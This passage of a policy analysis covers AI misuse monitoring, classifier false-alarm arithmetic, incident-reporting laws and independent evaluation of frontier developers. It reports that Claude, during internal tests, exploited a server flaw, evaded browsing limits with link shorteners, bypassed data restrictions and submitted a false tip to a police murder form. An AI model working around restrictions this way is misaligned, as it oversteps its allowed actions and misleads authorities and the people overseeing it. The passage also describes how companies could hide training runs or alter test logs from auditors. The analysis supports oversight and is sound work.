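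Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Samples of that size are good for learning about common uses but not about rare dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, each sample would contain two or three, and the minimum group size would probably exclude them. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

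Reviewers then read the conversations the software flagged and decide what to do. They can warn the user, limit the account, close it or, if someone's life is in danger, call the emergency services. Anthropic does not automatically punish accounts for being in a Clio group, since a group may include people who did nothing wrong. Closing one account achieves little if the attacker has ten more, so reviewers should first look for other accounts that behave the same way.

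Developers should add confirmed cases to their tests. When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the flags from its safety classifiers, it found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers had also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. A developer can use these mistakes to test its next classifier, and it probably would not have thought of them itself.

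### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 is seriously harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces

- 0.9 × 100 = 90 true alarms
- 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

About 0.9% of the alarms (90 of 10,090) are real. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000, but there are 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

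At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms would take about 840 hours a day. The developer would need around 180 full-time reviewers, each working 1,700 hours a year, and more than 99% of what they read would be harmless. Reviewers who see so few real cases are likely to become careless, which would lower the 90% further.

The usual remedy is a second, slower classifier that rechecks the alarms. The table shows how much the results change with the number of false alarms it lets through, assuming it keeps 90% of the true ones.

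| System | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Second classifier passes 10% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 90 hours |
| Second classifier passes 1% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% | 15 hours |

The setup in the last row needs only a few reviewers, but its figures may be optimistic. The second classifier could easily repeat the first one's mistakes, such as flagging a security professional's question about an attack. It also misses nine harmful conversations a day that the first one caught. That is a good trade for spam, but for biological weapons a developer might prefer to keep the larger number of alarms and pay for the reviewers.

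The false alarms also affect privacy, because with the first classifier alone, staff would read about 3.7 million harmless conversations a year. If the errors were random, someone who has one harmless conversation a day would have a 31% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice, some people are wrongly flagged more often, such as nurses who ask about overdoses.

The same classifier's alarms are much more reliable when the harm is common. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would produce about 9,000 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so nearly half would be real. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports how common the harm is.

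### What monitoring has found

Some of the most important findings from monitoring concern people in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. A test before release can measure how well a model responds to a suicidal person, but not how many suicidal people will use it.

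OpenAI cautioned that these estimates are sensitive to small errors. If its method caught 90% of real cases but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, a measured share of 0.15% would mean a true share of just under 0.06%. That would still be about 450,000 people a week, enough to justify the same safeguards.

Monitoring also uncovers organised misuse. In August 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign, which had used ChatGPT to write long articles for websites posing as news outlets. A request for one opinion article looks harmless, so red-teaming the model would probably not have exposed the campaign. Chat logs can't show whether a website published the article, so investigators need evidence from outside the company.

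Developers' own use of their models needs monitoring too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier that year. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task.

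In the case that attracted the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A behaviour test based on the same instructions would not have covered form submission either.

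*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Anthropic's monitoring therefore did not prevent any harm in this case. Privacy can't explain the delay, because the company was free to read its own test logs on the day it made them.

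*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger but makes the evaluations less realistic.

A developer can easily miss an incident in its own records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three break-ins. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and a fourth break-in turned up in that set in August. The company then ran a simple scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out.

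The larger search found all four known break-ins again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Developers could measure the share of missed incidents much better by hiding a hundred invented incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

### What developers cannot see

All of these methods need logs, and the developer gets none from a downloaded open-weight model or from a model that a bank or an army installs on its own computers. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data. The published research on Clio excluded business customers, as did the 2026 pilot. Anthropic also runs Clio on some paid API traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with these no-retention agreements.

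Missing data can lead a developer to badly underestimate misuse, because people who intend harm will prefer channels that aren't monitored. Suppose a developer can see 8 million of its 10 million daily conversations, and 80 of those are harmful. If the other 2 million are similar, they include another 20 harmful conversations. If attackers have moved to the unmonitored channels and the harm rate there is ten times higher, they include 200, and the developer sees less than a third of all harmful conversations. An attacker can also split a job between two companies' models so that neither company's log looks suspicious.

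Two other measures could supply some of the missing evidence. A business customer could run the developer's classifier on its own computers and send back only weekly counts of flagged messages, which would reveal a sudden rise without exposing any text. A company that builds products on someone else's model could accept a contractual duty to report serious misuse. Neither measure would affect a criminal with a downloaded copy of the model, who would switch the classifier off.

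For open-weight models, investigators have to start from the harm. Security firms can run decoy servers and study the attacks on them, and hospitals and the police can record cases in which they suspect AI played a part. This evidence can show that attacks are becoming more common or more skilful, but it seldom identifies the model. Victims may not suspect AI. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that a model had written it.

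### Privacy and surveillance

People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages, and many would be upset to learn that an employee might read what they wrote. If fear of being read stops a suicidal person from asking for help, monitoring has caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Governments may also demand chat logs, or press a company to look for dissidents as well as terrorists.

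Companies can also widen the search without outside pressure. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for unknown risks such as organised disinformation. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. This broke Anthropic's rules, but it is lawful and far from a catastrophic risk.

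Anthropic's promises to users also depend on why it is analysing their conversations. For research on general patterns, Anthropic says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual. In safety investigations, staff can trace results to an account and read flagged conversations. Both practices are defensible, but a user who has read only about the first could reasonably feel misled by the second, so developers should describe them together.

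Even the research use may leak information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In the audit for its 2026 pilot, testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed a weaker attacker than the pilot might attract. They want a mathematical guarantee of privacy instead of several imperfect filters. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees hard to apply to a system that writes descriptions in ordinary language. Until someone solves that problem, the safest course is to publish counts for fixed categories and keep the written descriptions inside the company.

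Some monitoring is still justified, because a developer that never looks can't stop someone who is using its model to attack a hospital. But these concerns justify limits on what the developer looks for and who reads the results. A regulator could also limit the number of harmless conversations that staff read for each harmful one they find. In the earlier example, that number is 111 with one classifier and slightly more than one with the better two-stage system. The regulator could allow a high number for biological weapons and require a low one for spam. People who lose their accounts should also be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

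### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

California, New York and Illinois use closely matching definitions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
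- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deadlines differ more, since California's normal deadline is much longer than the other two.

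| Instrument | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Faster deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 24 hours for the same risk, to the police or a public safety authority |
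| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The EU Code sets deadlines according to the type of harm and covers many more events than the American state laws do. Suppose a gang uses a model to write the exploit for a ransomware attack on a hospital, and three patients die because the hospital's systems are down. Under the state laws, this would probably not be a critical safety incident, since three deaths are far below the catastrophic threshold and the model followed the gang's instructions. Under the Code, the developer would have ten days to report the deaths, or two days if the attack did serious and irreversible damage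 to the hospital's operation. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The rules on stolen weights differ in a similar way. The state laws require a report only once the theft has led to death or injury, by which time the thieves may have copied the model many times. The Code treats the theft itself as a serious breach and allows five days to report it. The Code's rule is better because a warning is most useful before anyone has used the stolen model.

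The American deadlines are shorter for the events they do cover, and 72 hours is reasonable for a first report. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. A developer can supply these before it understands the cause.

The false police tip would almost certainly not be reportable under any of the four instruments, because nobody was hurt. If it had been reportable, Anthropic's nine days between discovery and notification would have met California's deadline and missed Illinois's by six days. Neither deadline would have covered the first 72 days, since both start only when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that seldom checks its logs can therefore report very late and still comply. Lawmakers could close this gap by also setting a maximum time between an event and the first automated check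 of its log, perhaps a week for a developer's own tests. None of the four instruments' reporting deadlines requires the developer to tell the affected organisation, which in this case most needed to know.

Extending the 72-hour duty to every harmful event would overwhelm the authorities. In the earlier example, the two-stage system confirms 81 harmful conversations a day, or about 30,000 a year, from one developer. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of California's law by Scott Singer and co-authors, says that early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A workable arrangement would keep the short deadlines for serious harm and stolen weights, and require a quarterly summary of lesser events such as the false tip. One false tip may mean little, but forty in a quarter, all from models working around restrictions,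 would give a regulator good reason to ask for the logs.

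## Verifying results through independent evaluators

A regulator who obtains a developer's logs still has to decide whether to believe them, because the developer wrote them, ran most of the tests and chose which results to publish. Independent evaluators can check this work if they have enough access, the right skills and no reason to please the company. They also need a clear assignment, because "independent evaluation" can mean several different jobs.

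### Auditing compliance, testing models and inspecting the company

Suppose a developer promises to run 200 cyber tests before each release and to delay the release if the model solves more than 50. The developer then reports that its new model solved 40.

A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. If the company promised to run 200 tests before a release, the auditor reads the records, confirms that all 200 took place in time, and interviews the person who approved the release. The company passes even if the tests were far too easy, because the auditor compares its conduct with its own rules.

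An outside tester examines the model itself. The tester may repeat some of the 200 tests to check the score, or design harder ones. The tester can find that the model is more dangerous than the company reported, but can't tell from these tests whether the company is using a more capable model internally.

Evaluators have to inspect the whole AI company, including all its models, its computing power, its security and how its managers make decisions. Brundage and colleagues consider this essential, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. Auditors may examine the public product while an important customer uses a version with weaker safeguards. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could run the model without any safeguards.

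Illinois mainly requires the compliance audit. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has followed the act and assess its internal controls. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor's report must account for every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

The Massachusetts amendment would add outside testing to a similar yearly audit. At least every 120 days, evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and review the developer's latest risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate. The Massachusetts Senate text gives them access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the right to ask questions. But the developer could make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. They would also see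 only material "reasonably necessary" for their work, so a company could dispute whether an experimental internal model qualifies.

### The dispute over Massachusetts

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts provisions, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that OpenAI expects the reviews to slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people, and that it wants other states to copy Illinois so that developers face one standard. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

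The comparison to taking apart a car's engine is fair about the depth of the work, but customers can keep using a model while evaluators test another copy of it. The state also could not use the findings to halt development, so the reviews would cause a delay only if the company chose to wait for them or if they took up too much of its staff's time.

OpenAI's argument for a single standard is stronger, since differing state rules create work that doesn't make anyone safer. A federal law would be the best solution. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest developers. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that Barry Finegold, the senator who sponsored the Massachusetts provisions, agrees that AI regulation should be a federal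 priority but thinks states should step in.

Anthropic calls the proposal the "clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company would find compliance easier than most because it already publishes risk reports and lets outsiders review them. It sponsored a poll of Massachusetts voters in which 65% were more concerned about AI's dangers and 16% were more excited about its benefits, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). Voters also supported the type of framework in the bill. The poll is useful evidence of public worry, but it doesn't show whether evaluators should come every four months or once a year.

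Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), had already objected to an earlier version of the bill that contained only the yearly audit. They argued that AI auditors had no recognised certification, licensing or oversight, so companies would have to buy a service that barely exists. They wanted Massachusetts to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut have chosen to do.

The Senate's amendment partly addresses this by requiring the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system. But the attorney general would have a year to produce the plan, while evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, so the first evaluators would work without state standards. Their experience would help the state write better standards, but the state should issue short interim rules on independence and methods before the evaluators start.

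The provisions may never take effect. Finegold is one of the six negotiators, but Mendelsohn reports that the House's chief budget negotiator has said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills under negotiation before the session ends on 5 January. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to agree.

### Four levels of assurance

The access a company gives an evaluator limits what they can conclude. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that readers can use to judge how far to trust an audit.

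| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
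| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; part of the model's internals, samples of test logs, interviews across the company | Careless work; selective reporting; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring system; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
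| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, several separate teams, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can find mistakes and negligence but would probably miss a competent fraud. A regulator who suspects a company of lying would therefore learn little from an AAL-1 audit, however skilled the auditors. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties don't trust each other at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

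In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that quick investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from an audit requirement.

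Even so, the 120-day evaluation schedule seems to be a bigger obstacle in Massachusetts than cost. Three AAL-1 evaluations a year would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, which is under 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers. But an AAL-2 review takes months, so evaluators would hardly finish one before the next was due. Developers would probably buy a series of shallow reviews or keep a permanent team of evaluators on site.

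### Government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms

Government institutes don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and their staff can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both rely on developers' cooperation, and the June 2026 executive order keeps early access for the US government voluntary.

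A government that wants to attract AI companies or buy their models may not welcome a bad result, and a new administration can change an institute's priorities. Public testers can also make serious mistakes, so someone should check how they work. In July 2026, a model attacked real people during one of the British institute's exercises.

Non-profit evaluators can specialise in questions with little commercial demand, such as whether a model would undermine its developer's controls. METR is the best-known example. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. But such a review isn't necessarily an audit. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

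METR is less constrained by money than it once was, since donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but security is a growing concern. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its public systems. Although it believes they reached nothing sensitive, an evaluator that holds a frontier company's secrets is an obvious target. A regime that requires deep access should therefore set security standards for evaluators as well as developers.

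Commercial firms already know how to examine confidential records and can hire quickly, so they are a natural choice for compliance audits. Their weakness is that they usually want the client to hire them again. Anthropic uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

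Competitors can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models to find problems that their own tests might have missed (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Few outsiders have comparable skills, so these tests are a useful addition to independent evaluation. But they are a poor substitute for it, because a company might exaggerate a rival's faults or go easy on the rival in the hope of similar treatment.

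A regulator can use different kinds of evaluators for different tasks. Government testers are best placed to assess biological weapons risks, non-profits to study a model's conduct, and commercial auditors to check thousands of records. The Massachusetts amendment would allow this if each evaluator stated exactly what it had covered and the evaluators together covered everything.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

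In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working in its offices with access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic says it arranged this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

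In METR's first large assessment under this kind of access, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

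The assessment also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In a report published in August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A compliance auditor might well have accepted the public statement because it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but only someone who could read the private version would have known how close that estimate was to two.

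However, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, which depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Some redactions are surely necessary, but a reader can't tell which. Evaluators could publish a list of every redaction, with the company's reason and whether the evaluator agrees. The Massachusetts amendment would require evaluators to give such an opinion on the redactions in a developer's risk report, and lawmakers could extend this requirement to the evaluators' own reports.

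Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR holds. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

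Gyges is right that METR lacks power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. In its November report, METR publicly corrected Anthropic's account and criticised the redactions, which is evidence against the stronger claim that its presence is useless. A law that guaranteed METR's access would keep this benefit and prevent Anthropic from ending that access. It would not fix the problem of social ties, which needs disclosure and regular changes of staff.

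OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR now works inside both companies and can compare their practices, but a mistake in its methods could affect the public's view of both.

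### Who pays, who chooses and who is qualified

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. The Massachusetts amendment gives preference to public or pooled funding, and otherwise lets the developer pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition prevents an open bribe, but an evaluator can still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

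Pooled funding would work better. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the state's law, and a similar fee could pay for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3 and above. For lower levels, they suggest that evaluators earn their income from several sources, disclose their terms and wait for a set period before moving between audit work and industry.

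Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a serious problem. If a developer can commission three separate reviews and publish only the most favourable, the public learns of the problem only if all three find it, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. The Massachusetts amendment would reduce this danger by requiring evaluators to publish their own reports, but the developer would still choose them and could avoid anyone with a reputation for thoroughness. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list.

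California has taken a step towards such a list. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026. SB 813 sets out how private verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The version of AB 1405 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025 would also let people report an auditor's misconduct through the register.

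Customers can learn from a register who the auditors are, but not whether they are any good. *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", which the two trade associations say don't yet exist. The people who help write the standards may also profit from them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier draft of that bill, notes that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the verifying bodies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a separate non-profit supervise auditors, using standards approved by the government, and have the power to withdraw accreditation.

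Evaluators are scarce, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the shortage is manageable for a narrow law. That assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. A full evaluation might cover four subjects: weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control, and automated AI research. If each subject took the same effort, evaluating one developer three times a year would take about 330 person-weeks, or seven full-time people. Evaluating five large developers would take about 35 people. A few organisations could probably assemble that many specialists, but not the hundreds they would need if lawmakers extended the duty to every company that adapts a model.

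### What the European Commission can demand

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, without the developer's invitation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how. The Commission first issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for ordinary queries through an API, the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect or change the system's state during an interaction. It can demand all the access that the company's own employees have. The developer must also make sure that technical limits, such as a slow connection, don't seriously hamper the evaluation.

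The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. With those logs, the developer could read the test questions and then train its next model on them or add a filter that catches only those requests. The Massachusetts amendment has no equivalent power, so the EU's access rules are stronger than the American ones in this important respect.

The Commission also chooses the experts, usually through an open call, and may then keep a standing list. It can appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert by giving written reasons, but it has no veto.

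This is the best arrangement for independence, though it may worsen the shortage. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such relationships but doesn't state that they always disqualify an expert. The Commission should probably accept an unpaid access agreement if the expert discloses it, because otherwise it might have to exclude many of the most experienced people. It should probably reject an expert whom the developer pays.

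### Matching the tests to the model in use

Even excellent tests may not reflect the model customers use, because the developer might supply an early version or change the model after the tests. Several technical methods can help establish that the results apply to the deployed model.

The most exact way to check that a model hasn't changed since it was tested is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single parameter in the model's weights produces a completely different code. Evaluators can record the code when they test the model and ask for it again six months later. But they need a trustworthy way to calculate it on the company's servers, because a dishonest company could send back the old code.

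Evaluators can take a statistical fingerprint from the outside by giving the tested version and the public product the same prompts many times and comparing how often each answer appears. If the tested version picks "heads" 70% of the time when asked to choose heads or tails, and the public version does so 60% of the time, about 350 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Brundage and colleagues include this method at AAL-2. It works best for detecting broad changes, since a developer could retrain a model to answer questions about one virus without affecting its choice between heads and tails. New instructions or filters can also change the answers, even when the weights are the same.

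Evaluators can also repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. In the earlier example, the company reported that its model solved 40 of 200 tasks, or 20%. If an evaluator repeats 50 of the 200, the model should solve about ten. It could easily solve 13 by chance, because its answers vary and the sample may contain more of the easy tasks. The probability of it solving 20 or more by chance is below one in 1,000. A result of 20 would suggest that the model can solve about 80 of the full set, well above the company's limit of 50.

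A hidden test set prevents the company from preparing for the questions, but only if the company can't see them while the evaluators use its computers. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials have so far covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, stresses that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. An evaluator should therefore keep the hidden questions and scoring rules so that a second evaluator can repeat the work.

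Signed logs make it harder to change recorded test results without being detected. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the company sends the auditor the latest hash, signed, every day. If an employee later changes a bad test result, that entry's hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, so the auditor can see that someone has altered the log. The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start, or a test that nobody recorded.

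To look for unrecorded work, auditors can compare a company's total computing power with the work in its records. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips provides 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records account for 95% of them, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in the other 5%, running at half their peak speed. That is an eighth of the EU threshold for systemic risk, but far more than anyone needs to train the refusals out of an existing model. Idle time and faults could also explain the gap, so auditors would need detailed usage data from each chip before accusing the company of hiding work.

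At AAL-4, the chips would supply some of that evidence. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. To hide that it ran a different model, a company would then have to defeat the chip's security as well as edit its own records. Inspectors would take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, since a compromised chip could sign false statements. These methods are still too immature to require by law, but a regulator can reasonably demand hashes, signed logs and repeated tests now.

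### How many records to check

Auditors rarely have time to read everything, but a random sample can reveal a surprising amount. Suppose a developer has 200 test records and 5% of them, or ten, are false. An auditor checks 30 at random. All ten false records escape if they are among the 170 that the auditor doesn't check. The chance of that is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19

so the auditor has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. Checking 51 records raises the chance to 95%.

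| False records among 200 | Chance of finding at least one in 30 checks | Chance in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 4 | 48% | 76% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% |

The method is good at detecting widespread falsification but poor at detecting a single false record. If a developer changed only the one result that would have stopped a release, an auditor who checked 30 records would probably miss it. Auditors should therefore check every record the release decision depended on and sample the rest. Even if the 30 sampled records contain no errors, as many as 17 of the 200 could still plausibly be false.

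The total number of records has little effect on how many an auditor needs to check. With 20,000 records instead of 200, and the same 5% false, 30 random checks would still find at least one false record about 79% of the time. An audit of a large company therefore doesn't need a proportionally larger sample. The percentages in the table apply only if the auditor, not the company, chooses the records. The auditor should also draw the sample only after the company has handed over a complete, signed list, so that nobody can remove unfavorable records.

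### Employees who talk to evaluators

An employee may know facts that never appear in a record, for example that a manager stopped a test when the results began to look bad, or that the company trained a model without telling the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for reporting such facts at the highest assurance levels, and rewards for people who reveal undisclosed computing. Illinois prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations of its act, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The Massachusetts amendment would prohibit contracts that stop staff responsible for managing critical-incident risk from making protected disclosures.

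These protections may not cover an employee who discloses sensitive information in an ordinary conversation with an embedded evaluator, without alleging that anyone broke the law. A dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

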